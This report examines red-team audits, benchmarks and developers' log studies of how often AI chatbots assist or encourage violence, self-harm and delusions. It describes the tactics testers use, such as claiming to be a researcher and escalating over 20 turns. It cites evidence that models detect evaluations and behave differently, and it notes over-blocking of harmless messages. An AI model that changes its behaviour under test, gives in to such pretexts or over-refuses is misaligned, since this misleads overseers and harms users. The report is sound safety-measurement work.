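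The reason a user gives can affect whether a chatbot complies more than the request itself does. *Guardrails Under Test* reports an experiment in which 27 models received the same technical requests with different explanations. The models complied 17% of the time when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Kaun says that in earlier CCDH tests of ChatGPT on self-harm and similar subjects, testers easily got past the filters by claiming that the request was for a friend or a presentation. A tester can therefore more than double the compliance rate by changing a sentence, though not all of the extra compliance is necessarily a fault, because real researchers ask these questions too.

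The user's age can also skew a comparison between chatbots. Steel and colleagues note that Anthropic requires Claude's users to affirm that they are adults, whereas ChatGPT accepts teenagers. A tester therefore can't openly register as a 13-year-old on Claude, so the two chatbots may have had different information about the user.

### Choosing the app or the developer interface

Testers can type prompts into the consumer app or send them from their own software through the developer interface (API). Tests are easier to automate through the API, which most deployers also build on. Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both ways, and ChatGPT produced harmful content in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% through the app.

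Steel and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the app's extra safeguards from the effect of the model. OpenAI's free app ran a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, 93% of the time and its flagship GPT-5.5 the rest of the time, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat. They also reached the APIs through a broker, whose routing might have affected the results. Testing the app is the right way to learn how a developer treats its own users, though a free account reveals little about what paying customers get. Testing the API gives a better idea of how the model will behave for a deployer that adds no safeguards.

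### Fixing the number of turns and repeats

More turns give a chatbot more chances to fail. If it has a 3% chance of failing at each turn, it will fail at least once in 46% of 20-turn conversations. Steel and colleagues used a program that opens with a harmless topic and pushes towards a harmful goal for up to 20 turns. They kept the highest score from each attempt, so a longer conversation can raise the measured rate but not lower it. *Killer Apps* scored responses to only two prompts per scenario, which makes its 97% for Meta AI more striking.

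Chatbots may also get worse as a conversation goes on, as Microsoft found with Bing in 2023. Dukić and colleagues allowed up to ten prompts per conversation, and the mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end. The testers based many of their follow-up prompts on the chatbot's last reply, pressing harder where they saw a weakness. This is more realistic than a fixed script but harder to repeat, and it is harder to tell whether the score rose because the chatbot became less safe or because the prompts became more probing.

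Testers need to repeat requests because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a chatbot fails on a given request 30% of the time, one try will miss the fault 70% of the time, and three tries will miss it 34% of the time. Steel and colleagues made up to three attempts at each combination of product, language and harmful goal. In 27% of the combinations, at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. The figure was 50% for Gemini and 5% for Claude. Some of this inconsistency came from the attacking program, which wrote new messages each time.

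### Grading the responses and checking the graders

Human graders are slow, but they can recognise irony, hints and half-hearted warnings. Dukić and colleagues had two analysts hold parallel conversations from the same opening prompts. Each analyst scored both sets of responses independently, and then the two discussed their differences. In fewer than a hundred cases they still disagreed, so they averaged their scores.

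Steel and colleagues used another language model as the judge, from a company whose products they were not testing. It followed a published rubric called StrongREJECT:

$$\text{score} = (1-R)\,\frac{C+S-2}{8}.$$

$R$ is 1 if the chatbot refused and 0 if it didn't, while $C$ and $S$ rate how convincing and how specific the response is, each from 1 to 5. An attempt counts as a success for the attacker if it scores at least 0.75, as it would with two ratings of 4. This works well for measuring assistance. But if the attacker wants a plan and the chatbot only approves of the attack in one warm sentence, the response might get 5 for convincingness and 1 for specificity. It would then score 0.5 and not count as a success, so a test of endorsement needs a different rubric.

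Raw agreement between graders is a poor check when failures are rare. Two graders who each flag 5% of responses at random will agree on 90.5% of them by luck. If they actually agree on 95%, the usual correction for luck, Cohen's kappa, gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.95-0.905}{1-0.905} \approx 0.47,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A tester who reported only the 95% would be hiding a mediocre result.

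Even consistent graders can be wrong. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of real failures that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$sp + f(1-p).$$

With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, a chatbot that truly fails 60% of the time has a measured failure rate of 56%, which is close enough. One that truly fails 2% of the time has a measured rate of 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of its recorded failures are false alarms. Grading errors therefore distort comparisons most among chatbots that rarely fail. The judge in Steel and colleagues' audit seems to avoid false alarms well, at least with refusals. It scored every response in conversations of up to 20 turns, and a 5% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged 64% of the 20-turn conversations. The judge flagged one of the 60 conversations held with Claude through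 the API.

### What Killer Apps found

The CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, with two prompts for each, between 5 November and 11 December 2025, and published the results on 11 March 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that they tried each combination twice, for 720 responses in all. Each chatbot therefore gave 72 responses. According to Steel and colleagues, the chatbots assisted in 76% of responses overall.

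| Chatbot | Responses that assisted | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | |
| Meta AI | 97% | |
| ChatGPT | 61% | Occasionally discouraged violence |
| DeepSeek | More than half | Occasionally discouraged violence |
| Character.AI | More than half | Encouraged violence in 7 cases |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | More than half | |
| Snapchat My AI | Less than half | Refused more than half the time |
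| Claude | Less than half | Refused 68% of the time and discouraged violence 76% of the time |

ChatGPT's 61% comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. Claude's two percentages imply that at least six of its 72 responses discouraged the attack but did not count as refusals, so a warning does not necessarily mean the chatbot withheld help.

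The study assessed encouragement separately from assistance. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, suggested shooting a health insurance executive and assaulting a politician, according to *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces the key findings. It adds that no other chatbot explicitly encouraged violence in this way. That finding depends a little on how one reads a DeepSeek response that, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, wished the would-be attacker a happy and safe shooting. The graders apparently classed the response as assistance and did not count its cheerful ending as explicit encouragement, but other graders might have.

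The distinction between assisting and encouraging violence matters a lot for the claim that companies prevent extreme failures on their own. Most of the headlines were about assistance, where eight of the ten chatbots did badly. Nine of the ten did well on explicit encouragement, which is closer to what the strongest version of the claim covers. Character.AI is still a clear counterexample. If its seven cases were separate responses, it urged violence in almost 10% of its test responses, even though it had a brand to protect and had already received a great deal of bad publicity.

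OpenAI called the study "flawed and misleading". IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that OpenAI and Google pointed to newer models with better safeguards, that Meta had taken steps to fix the problems, and that Character.AI cited its disclaimers that all conversations are fictional. OpenAI's complaint has some merit. The CCDH campaigns for tighter regulation, it wrote scenarios that were likely to embarrass companies, and it counted information that any search engine would supply. Gizmodo, which has no chatbot to defend, also thought the study's statistical rigour was limited. But these flaws applied to every chatbot in the study, so they don't explain why Claude refused most of the requests while Perplexity refused none.

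The companies' claims about newer models are more useful than their other replies because anyone can check them by running the same scenarios again. Repeating the tests is also the best way to find out whether criticism changes a developer's conduct. Pointing to a disclaimer is a weaker reply, since a disclaimer doesn't change the chatbot's response.

### The Media Ecosystem Observatory's audit

Steel and colleagues at McGill University's Media Ecosystem Observatory and its Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy tested chatbots in May and June 2026. They took their categories of harm from a Canadian online-safety bill. Their ten harmful goals included planning an attack on a public place, writing material to recruit extremists and stirring up hatred, but also child self-harm, bullying and making fake intimate images. They attempted each goal in English and French. In 145 of 420 valid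 attempts (35%), the chatbot produced the harmful content in full.

| Product | Failure rate through the API | Failure rate in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No API available | 5% |

Because these rates cover all six categories of harm, they don't directly measure support for violence. All four of Claude's failures in the app involved intimate images, while Gemini helped with terrorism in eight of nine English attempts through the API. Each category had too few attempts to give a precise rate, but eight of nine is clearly high.

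Meta AI's low rate came from a filter that stopped 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message rather than at the dangerous request, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The filter probably explains part of the gap between Meta AI's 5% here and its 97% in *Killer Apps*. The attacking program rarely got far enough to ask for anything harmful, so the audit provides little evidence of how Meta AI would have responded. Steel and colleagues did not score harmless requests that chatbots wrongly blocked, and they acknowledge that a useless product can look perfectly safe on such a test.

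A grader who treats a helpline number as a sign of safety will also miss some serious failures. In the self-harm conversations, chatbots offered a crisis line or similar resource 58% of the time, but in three of those conversations they went on to produce the harmful content. In the conversations about inciting violence, they offered one only 12% of the time and typically reused the wording of suicide hotlines.

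### What standard benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and grading rules that testers can run on each new model. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a group that works against terrorist use of the internet, launched its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July. *Guardrails Under Test* reports the pilot, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. About a third of the responses would help someone build a weapon or prepare an attack meant to kill many people.

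The models fully refused 57% of the requests. They answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. They refused about 80% of the questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about subjects such as avoiding detection, which suggests that developers had guarded against the questions they expected. The sample included two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. These complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which shows that the benchmark can detect an unsafe model. Without these two models, the rate of full refusals would be about 61%, assuming every model was asked the same number of questions.

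Every question in the pilot was a single text message with no follow-up, so the article calls its figures lower bounds. They probably are for a persistent attacker, but not for how often ordinary users get harmful responses, because those users rarely ask for such things. The averages also describe the big consumer products poorly, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A benchmark built around uplift will also pass a chatbot that gives an angry man no useful information but tells him he is right to want revenge.

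The Elevate benchmark is meant to cover that last gap. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, its makers, Windeler and Rice, cite the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose perpetrator allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. For *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Rice about testing 11 chatbots. In some scenarios the user looks for information, and in others the user airs a grievance and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it. A chatbot fails if most of the human judges say it did. Rice said people disagreed about where to draw the line, as one would expect when the user may only be venting. A majority vote hides how close each case was, so it would help to publish the split as well.

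### What a clean score can hide

Nine of the ten chatbots in *Killer Apps* gave no explicit encouragement in 72 responses. To see how much that proves, suppose that a chatbot's true rate of encouragement in such scenarios is $p$ and that its responses are independent. The chance of seeing none in 72 is $(1-p)^{72}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual 95% level:

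$$(1-p)^{72} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/72} \approx 4.1\%.$$

By the rule of three, a chatbot's true rate of encouraging violence could still be as high as about $3/n$ after $n$ clean responses. So a chatbot that never encouraged violence in this study might do so in up to 1 in 25 such responses.

The real uncertainty is larger because the 72 responses came from only 18 scenarios. A chatbot that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, which makes the second try less informative. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size,

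$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per scenario, here four, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of one half, the 72 responses are worth about 29 and the limit rises to 10%. If all the responses to a scenario are certain to turn out alike, the study has only 18 independent observations and the limit is 15%. More scenarios would help much more than more repeats.

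Small samples also make the measured failure rates imprecise. ChatGPT's measured rate is 61%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 72%, even if all the responses were independent. Perplexity and Meta AI differ by two responses, which could easily be due to chance. In the Canadian audit, Claude's 2% through the API comes from a single failure in 60 attempts, and its true rate could be almost 9%. Gemini's could be anywhere from 49% to 73%. The two ranges are far apart, so the difference between the products is real even though neither rate is precise.

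A small test can therefore show that a developer has been careless, but passing it doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. To show with 95% confidence that extreme failures occur in fewer than one conversation in a million, a tester would need about three million conversations with no such failure. Finding failures that rare requires data from real users.

### Staged conversations and real ones

These failure rates don't estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because testers choose scenarios that are dangerous and nobody knows what share of real conversations resemble them. Steel and colleagues say that their program imitates a determined user who knows something about getting round safeguards, not someone naively asking for information. Dukić and colleagues avoided such tricks, which may partly explain why they found so few high-risk responses from mainstream chatbots, although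 they were also looking for a different fault.

Still, the situation staged in the tests does occur. *Guardrails Under Test* counts more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. In some respects the tests are probably easier for chatbots to pass than real use would be, because they use new accounts, while a real user may have talked to the same chatbot for months, and the chatbot may remember those conversations.

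Steel and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can detect an evaluation and behave differently, so even a well-isolated test might not show their normal behaviour. A supposed 13-year-old who makes a racist remark and then asks about weapons could well look scripted. If models are more careful when they detect a test, the measured failure rates are too low. This would mainly cast doubt on low rates such as Claude's 2%, since Gemini failed most of the time even if it detected the test. The measured rates could instead be too high if a model treats an artificial scenario as fiction and plays along. Researchers could check for these errors by rewriting the same scenarios in the style of real conversations and seeing whether the failure rate changes.

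### What the gap between developers says about incentives

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all sell chatbots under their own names and risk bad publicity and lawsuits. Kaun argues that Claude proves guardrails are possible and that most companies choose not to use them. Steel and colleagues likewise call the gap a fixable design choice. The evidence supports their view that guardrails are feasible. Steel and colleagues' whole audit cost about $42 in fees, not counting their own computers, so a developer with a 60% failure rate could easily have discovered it. Preventing the failures costs more, but perhaps not much more by these companies' standards. In a test of one of Anthropic's filters, 405 people tried to defeat it for $95,000 in prizes. The larger drawback may be that a stricter chatbot also refuses legitimate requests.

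The incentives these developers share did not make every developer's chatbot safe against a determined user. Google's result is especially hard to reconcile with the theory that reputation keeps companies careful, since a scandal could damage Google's many other products. The best defence of the theory is probably that customers don't punish this kind of failure. They might well forgive a chatbot that gives in to someone who spent 20 turns manipulating it, but not one that urges an ordinary user to kill. If so, we would expect low rates of encouragement and high rates of assistance, which is roughly what the tests found.

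Claude may have done better because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may care more about safety, because Anthropic's staff care more about it, or because its training methods work better. Comparing failure rates cannot separate these explanations, since there are only four developers and they differ in many ways.

Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects excessive caution, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't, but that nothing comparable corrects excessive permissiveness. The audit didn't test this argument, but it found that Meta AI was refusing harmless messages and locking people out for a day, which fits the argument poorly. Perhaps Meta loses few users this way because its chatbot is built into apps that billions of people already use.

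The worst result in any of these tests came from Arya, a chatbot offered by Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Dukić and colleagues rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses high-risk. Gab presumably loses few users over such responses, because many of them came for that kind of content.

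## Estimating how often harmful outputs reach real users

Prevalence, unlike a failure rate on a test, depends on how often dangerous conversations happen as well as on how the chatbot handles them. If conversations of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of real use, and the chatbot gives a harmful output in a share $r_k$ of them, the prevalence of harmful outputs is

$$q = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Outside tests estimate some of the failure rates $r_k$ but none of the shares $w_k$. Suppose a chatbot encourages violence in 10% of its conversations with people who are planning an attack. If one conversation in 100,000 is with such a person, these failures affect one conversation in a million. If one in 1,000 is, they affect one in 10,000. An outside test would give the same result in both cases.

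*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared how often OpenAI's models gave unsafe replies to the company's hardest test prompts and in samples of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm in 1.3% of the tests but in only 3.7 of every 100,000 real replies, about 350 times less often. The tests were also a poor guide to whether a new model was better or worse than the last. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on tests about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Among the rates that changed by at least half between one model and the next, the tests got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

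Developers make such tests hard on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its mental-health tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that a new model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, ABC7 News apparently mistook the other 9% for a rate among real users and reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time.

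Evidence about real users comes from developers' logs, from conversations that users donate or insiders leak, and from public records of incidents.

### Counting in a developer's logs

A developer can draw a random sample of its stored conversations and count the harmful outputs. The sample has to be large. If the prevalence is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no harmful output, while a sample of a million should contain about 100, give or take 20. A million conversations are too many for people to read, so developers use a classifier, now usually another language model with written instructions on what to flag.

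When harmful outputs are this rare, even a good classifier is wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged conversation is really harmful is therefore

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 8\%.$$

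A developer that simply reported the share of flagged conversations would overstate the prevalence about elevenfold.

In principle, the developer can correct for this by inverting the earlier formula for grading errors. With $m$ as the share of conversations flagged, $s$ as the share of harmful ones caught and $f$ as the false-alarm rate, the true prevalence is

$$q = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, $f$. If the developer believed that $f$ was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, its estimate would be twice the true value. If it believed $f$ was 0.11%, its estimate would be negative. To measure $f$ that precisely, the developer would have to run the classifier on nearly 400,000 conversations that it already knew to be harmless.

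It takes less work to have people read only what the classifier flags and discard the false alarms. Moore, Anthis and colleagues did this for the most sensitive categories in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Two researchers read all 133 user messages that a language model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed 82. But reading flagged messages doesn't reveal what the classifier missed. In the example above, the ten missed conversations are among almost a million unflagged ones, so someone reading those at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one. A developer can plant known cases to see how many the classifier catches, but invented cases may lack the euphemisms that real people use for suicide.

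### What OpenAI's October 2025 figures count

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. The last column below applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
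| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would double-count them. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

All of these figures count users in distress, not harmful replies. They would be well above zero even if ChatGPT had handled every conversation perfectly, because people have crises with or without a chatbot. To estimate how common harmful outputs are, we would also need the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT replied badly, which OpenAI did not publish. It said only that it had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its self-harm guidelines by an estimated 65%, without giving the original rate. A reply can also fall short of the guidelines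 without doing any harm.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, because the events are so rare that small differences in measurement matter a great deal. Experts also disagree about which replies are bad. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. This doesn't contradict the 0.07% figure, since most people who are prone to delusions presumably aren't having a crisis in any given week. A more damaging finding is that earlier in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation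 material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. A financial incentive to reduce those last two harms couldn't have done much while OpenAI wasn't counting them.

### Later counts of harmful replies

Since then, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures that describe what the chatbot did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one.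 About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The researchers calculated that, at this rate of severe distortion potential, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.048% runs from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless conversations, the resulting error would be larger than the width of the interval. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this counts the two as agreeing even when a person rated a conversation moderate and the model rated it severe. The first step also excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. That makes sense for a study of how chatbots affect their users' autonomy, but it means that we can learn almost nothing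 from the figures about people planning violence.

Williams and colleagues cover violence. They sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026, and another model graded the last reply in each.

| Kind of reply | Per 100,000 real replies | Failure rate on hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot | 32.1 | No comparable test |
| Going along with requests about violent crime | 15.9 | 2.9% |
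| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | No comparable test |
| Praising or assisting extremist causes | 4.6 | 0% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 1.3% |

These figures are the closest thing to a published rate of harmful outputs at a leading developer. The percentages are low, but they represent a large number of replies. If 800 million people each received ten replies a week, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would mean almost 300,000 unsafe replies about self-harm every week. The category includes both serious encouragement and milder lapses. If 3% of these unsafe replies were extreme failures, extreme failures on this subject alone would make up more than one in a million of all replies.

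Some of the flagged replies may be false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged four replies in 100,000, those errors could account for the whole self-harm figure. The sample may also miss some of the worst conversations. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data, and people with something to hide seem more likely to choose those settings. It also covered only the "Thinking" versions of the models, although OpenAI has since described GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI reported that a new safeguard for that model improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are relative improvements on tests, so they don't measure how many users get unsafe replies.

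Figures from OpenAI's publications allow a very rough guess at the missing number, the share of replies to suicidal messages that were unsafe. In autumn 2025, about 50 in every 100,000 ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and GPT-5 gave 5.6 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000. If the two samples were comparable, about one in nine replies to suicidal messages would have been unsafe. But the samples covered different users and models, and OpenAI didn't specify whether "messages" included the chatbot's own, so the real share could be much lower or higher. OpenAI could calculate it properly from its own logs.

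Developers would ideally know these rates before releasing a model. Williams and colleagues tried to predict them by taking real conversations with the previous model and having the new model write the next reply. They forecast a self-harm rate of 5.5 per 100,000 and later observed 3.7. Their worst forecast, for a form of dishonesty about web searches, was 21 times too low. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that the old model's rates would continue, although it did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It also helps address the concern that models behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector classified at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, and the simulated conversations looked much more like the real ones.

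### Failures too rare to find by sampling

If the tolerable prevalence is one in a million, even these samples are too small. By the rule of three, a sample of 700,000 with no failures would only show that the rate is below about 4.3 in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure, assuming a perfect classifier. A classifier that catches half of the failures doubles the number to six million, and one that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 gives people 300 false alarms to read per three million conversations. If one real failure turns up among the three million, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million and the developer has to sample more conversations.

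Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to address this problem by measuring each prompt's chance of getting a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that a chatbot refuses today might get a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. The researchers can measure this chance even if the harmful reply never appears, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible text, including a harmful answer that they have specified. The prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities carry most of the risk, so the researchers look at how fast the highest probabilities rise as they add more prompts.

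Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = \alpha + \beta \ln n,$$

which is a straight line if one plots the left side against $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten most failure-prone prompts in a small test and extend it. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. Making the set of prompts ten times as large has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the next two tenfold increases shrink it by a third each time, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then produce the harmful reply about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

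They tried this on prompts asking Claude models for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close. Of all these forecasts, 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk. They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful reply when each of many prompts is used once. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when based on 1,000 prompts.

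This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure will probably appear after release. It is much too coarse to show that one company's chatbot is twice as safe as another's, or that a company halved its failures after a scandal. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that future users would send the same kinds of prompts as the test, which stops being true once a trick for bypassing safeguards spreads online. Their method works best when the harmful answer is easy to specify in advance, such as a recipe with key ingredients. Endorsements of violence are harder to specify because they can be worded in countless ways.

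Small differences in wording can also change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found this by having a language model reword harmful requests 25 times each. The researchers used importance sampling, which makes harmful outputs more common and then gives each one less weight. If they make an output 1,000 times as likely, they count each occurrence as a thousandth. This saves a lot of computing, but researchers still need real conversations to find out which wordings people use.

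### Conversations that users donate or insiders leak

Outsiders can read some real conversations if users share them. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 10% of the time. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures, 33% and 17%, for how often it encouraged violence.

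This sample can't show how common such outputs are among all users, because the researchers recruited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, some of them through a support group. Someone whom a chatbot had talked out of violence would have had no reason to join the study. The 82 violent messages also came from at most 19 people, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default before the researchers began collecting data.

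Donated conversations are better evidence of what a developer could have noticed than of how common harmful outputs are. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of one man's conversations with ChatGPT during a delusional episode, with his permission. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to the man, so the company had tools that could have caught this case.

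Leaks are rarer and also selective, because the leaker decides what to pass on. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations, some of them highly personal, to help improve OpenAI's models. This gives some information about who reads the logs, but leaked prompts are not a random sample, so they can't show how often the chatbot replies badly.

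### What incident records can and cannot count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that finds cases by automatically scanning news stories. Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, and a well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. But neither measures how much people use chatbots, so neither can show how often harm occurs. If the number of incidents doubles, chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested.

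In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources for cases in which a chatbot had harmed the organisation that deployed it. They kept 68 conversations with reliable public evidence of the exact exchange. Reputational damage was the main harm to the deployer in almost 90% of the incidents they analysed, and in about a fifth of those it was severe, often ending with the company taking the chatbot offline. Legal liability was the main harm in most of the rest, and financial loss in only two cases.

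A database of incidents compiled from the news can't show how often harmful outputs damage a company's reputation, because it omits outputs that were never reported. A high rate of reputational damage in the database therefore doesn't establish that companies have a strong commercial incentive to prevent harmful outputs. Suppose that chatbots give 100,000 harmful outputs in a year and 100 of them make the news. Ninety of those damage a company's reputation, and the other ten lead mainly to legal trouble. The database will show reputational damage in 90% of incidents, even though only 0.09% of harmful outputs caused such damage. If chatbots had given ten million harmful outputs and the same 100 had made the news, the database would look the same.

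The definition of severity makes this worse. Le Jeune and colleagues rated an incident as highly severe if, among other things, it got bad coverage in major international media, so the same newspaper article can both bring a case into the collection and make it count as severe. They acknowledge that relying on publicised failures probably influenced their result.

Their figures on how companies responded may be more informative. The deployer made no operational change in 69% of incidents, patched the system in 19%, and shut it down in 12%. Companies presumably respond more often to failures that make the news, so the share of all harmful outputs that lead to a change is probably below 31%. But some companies may have fixed the fault without announcing it, and many of the incidents were minor. More than a third involved false information, and far fewer involved anything like encouraging violence.

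Researchers sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. If one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both, the second contains two-thirds of the first's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there are 120 in total. This only works if the lists are independent, and these two rely on much of the same news coverage. Conversations that no journalist hears about will be missing from both, so the estimate will be too low.

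Such conversations clearly exist. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she had kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Finding these cases took reporters at a major newspaper, and their count doesn't show how many others there were. Incident records are better suited to studying what publicised failures cost a company, for instance by matching the records with its financial filings.

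### Who can see what

Only the developer can count harmful outputs across all of its users. A family may know exactly what happened to one person but not whether it happened to anyone else. Even the developer may have few people reviewing conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Developers also rarely learn what a user did after closing the app.

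Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations as a partial substitute for a company's private logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent logs. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly picked the better of two models 64% of the time. Anyone could do the same with another company's model. But people who agree to publish their conversations are probably less likely to confess a plan to kill someone, and nobody has checked the method against other developers' private logs.

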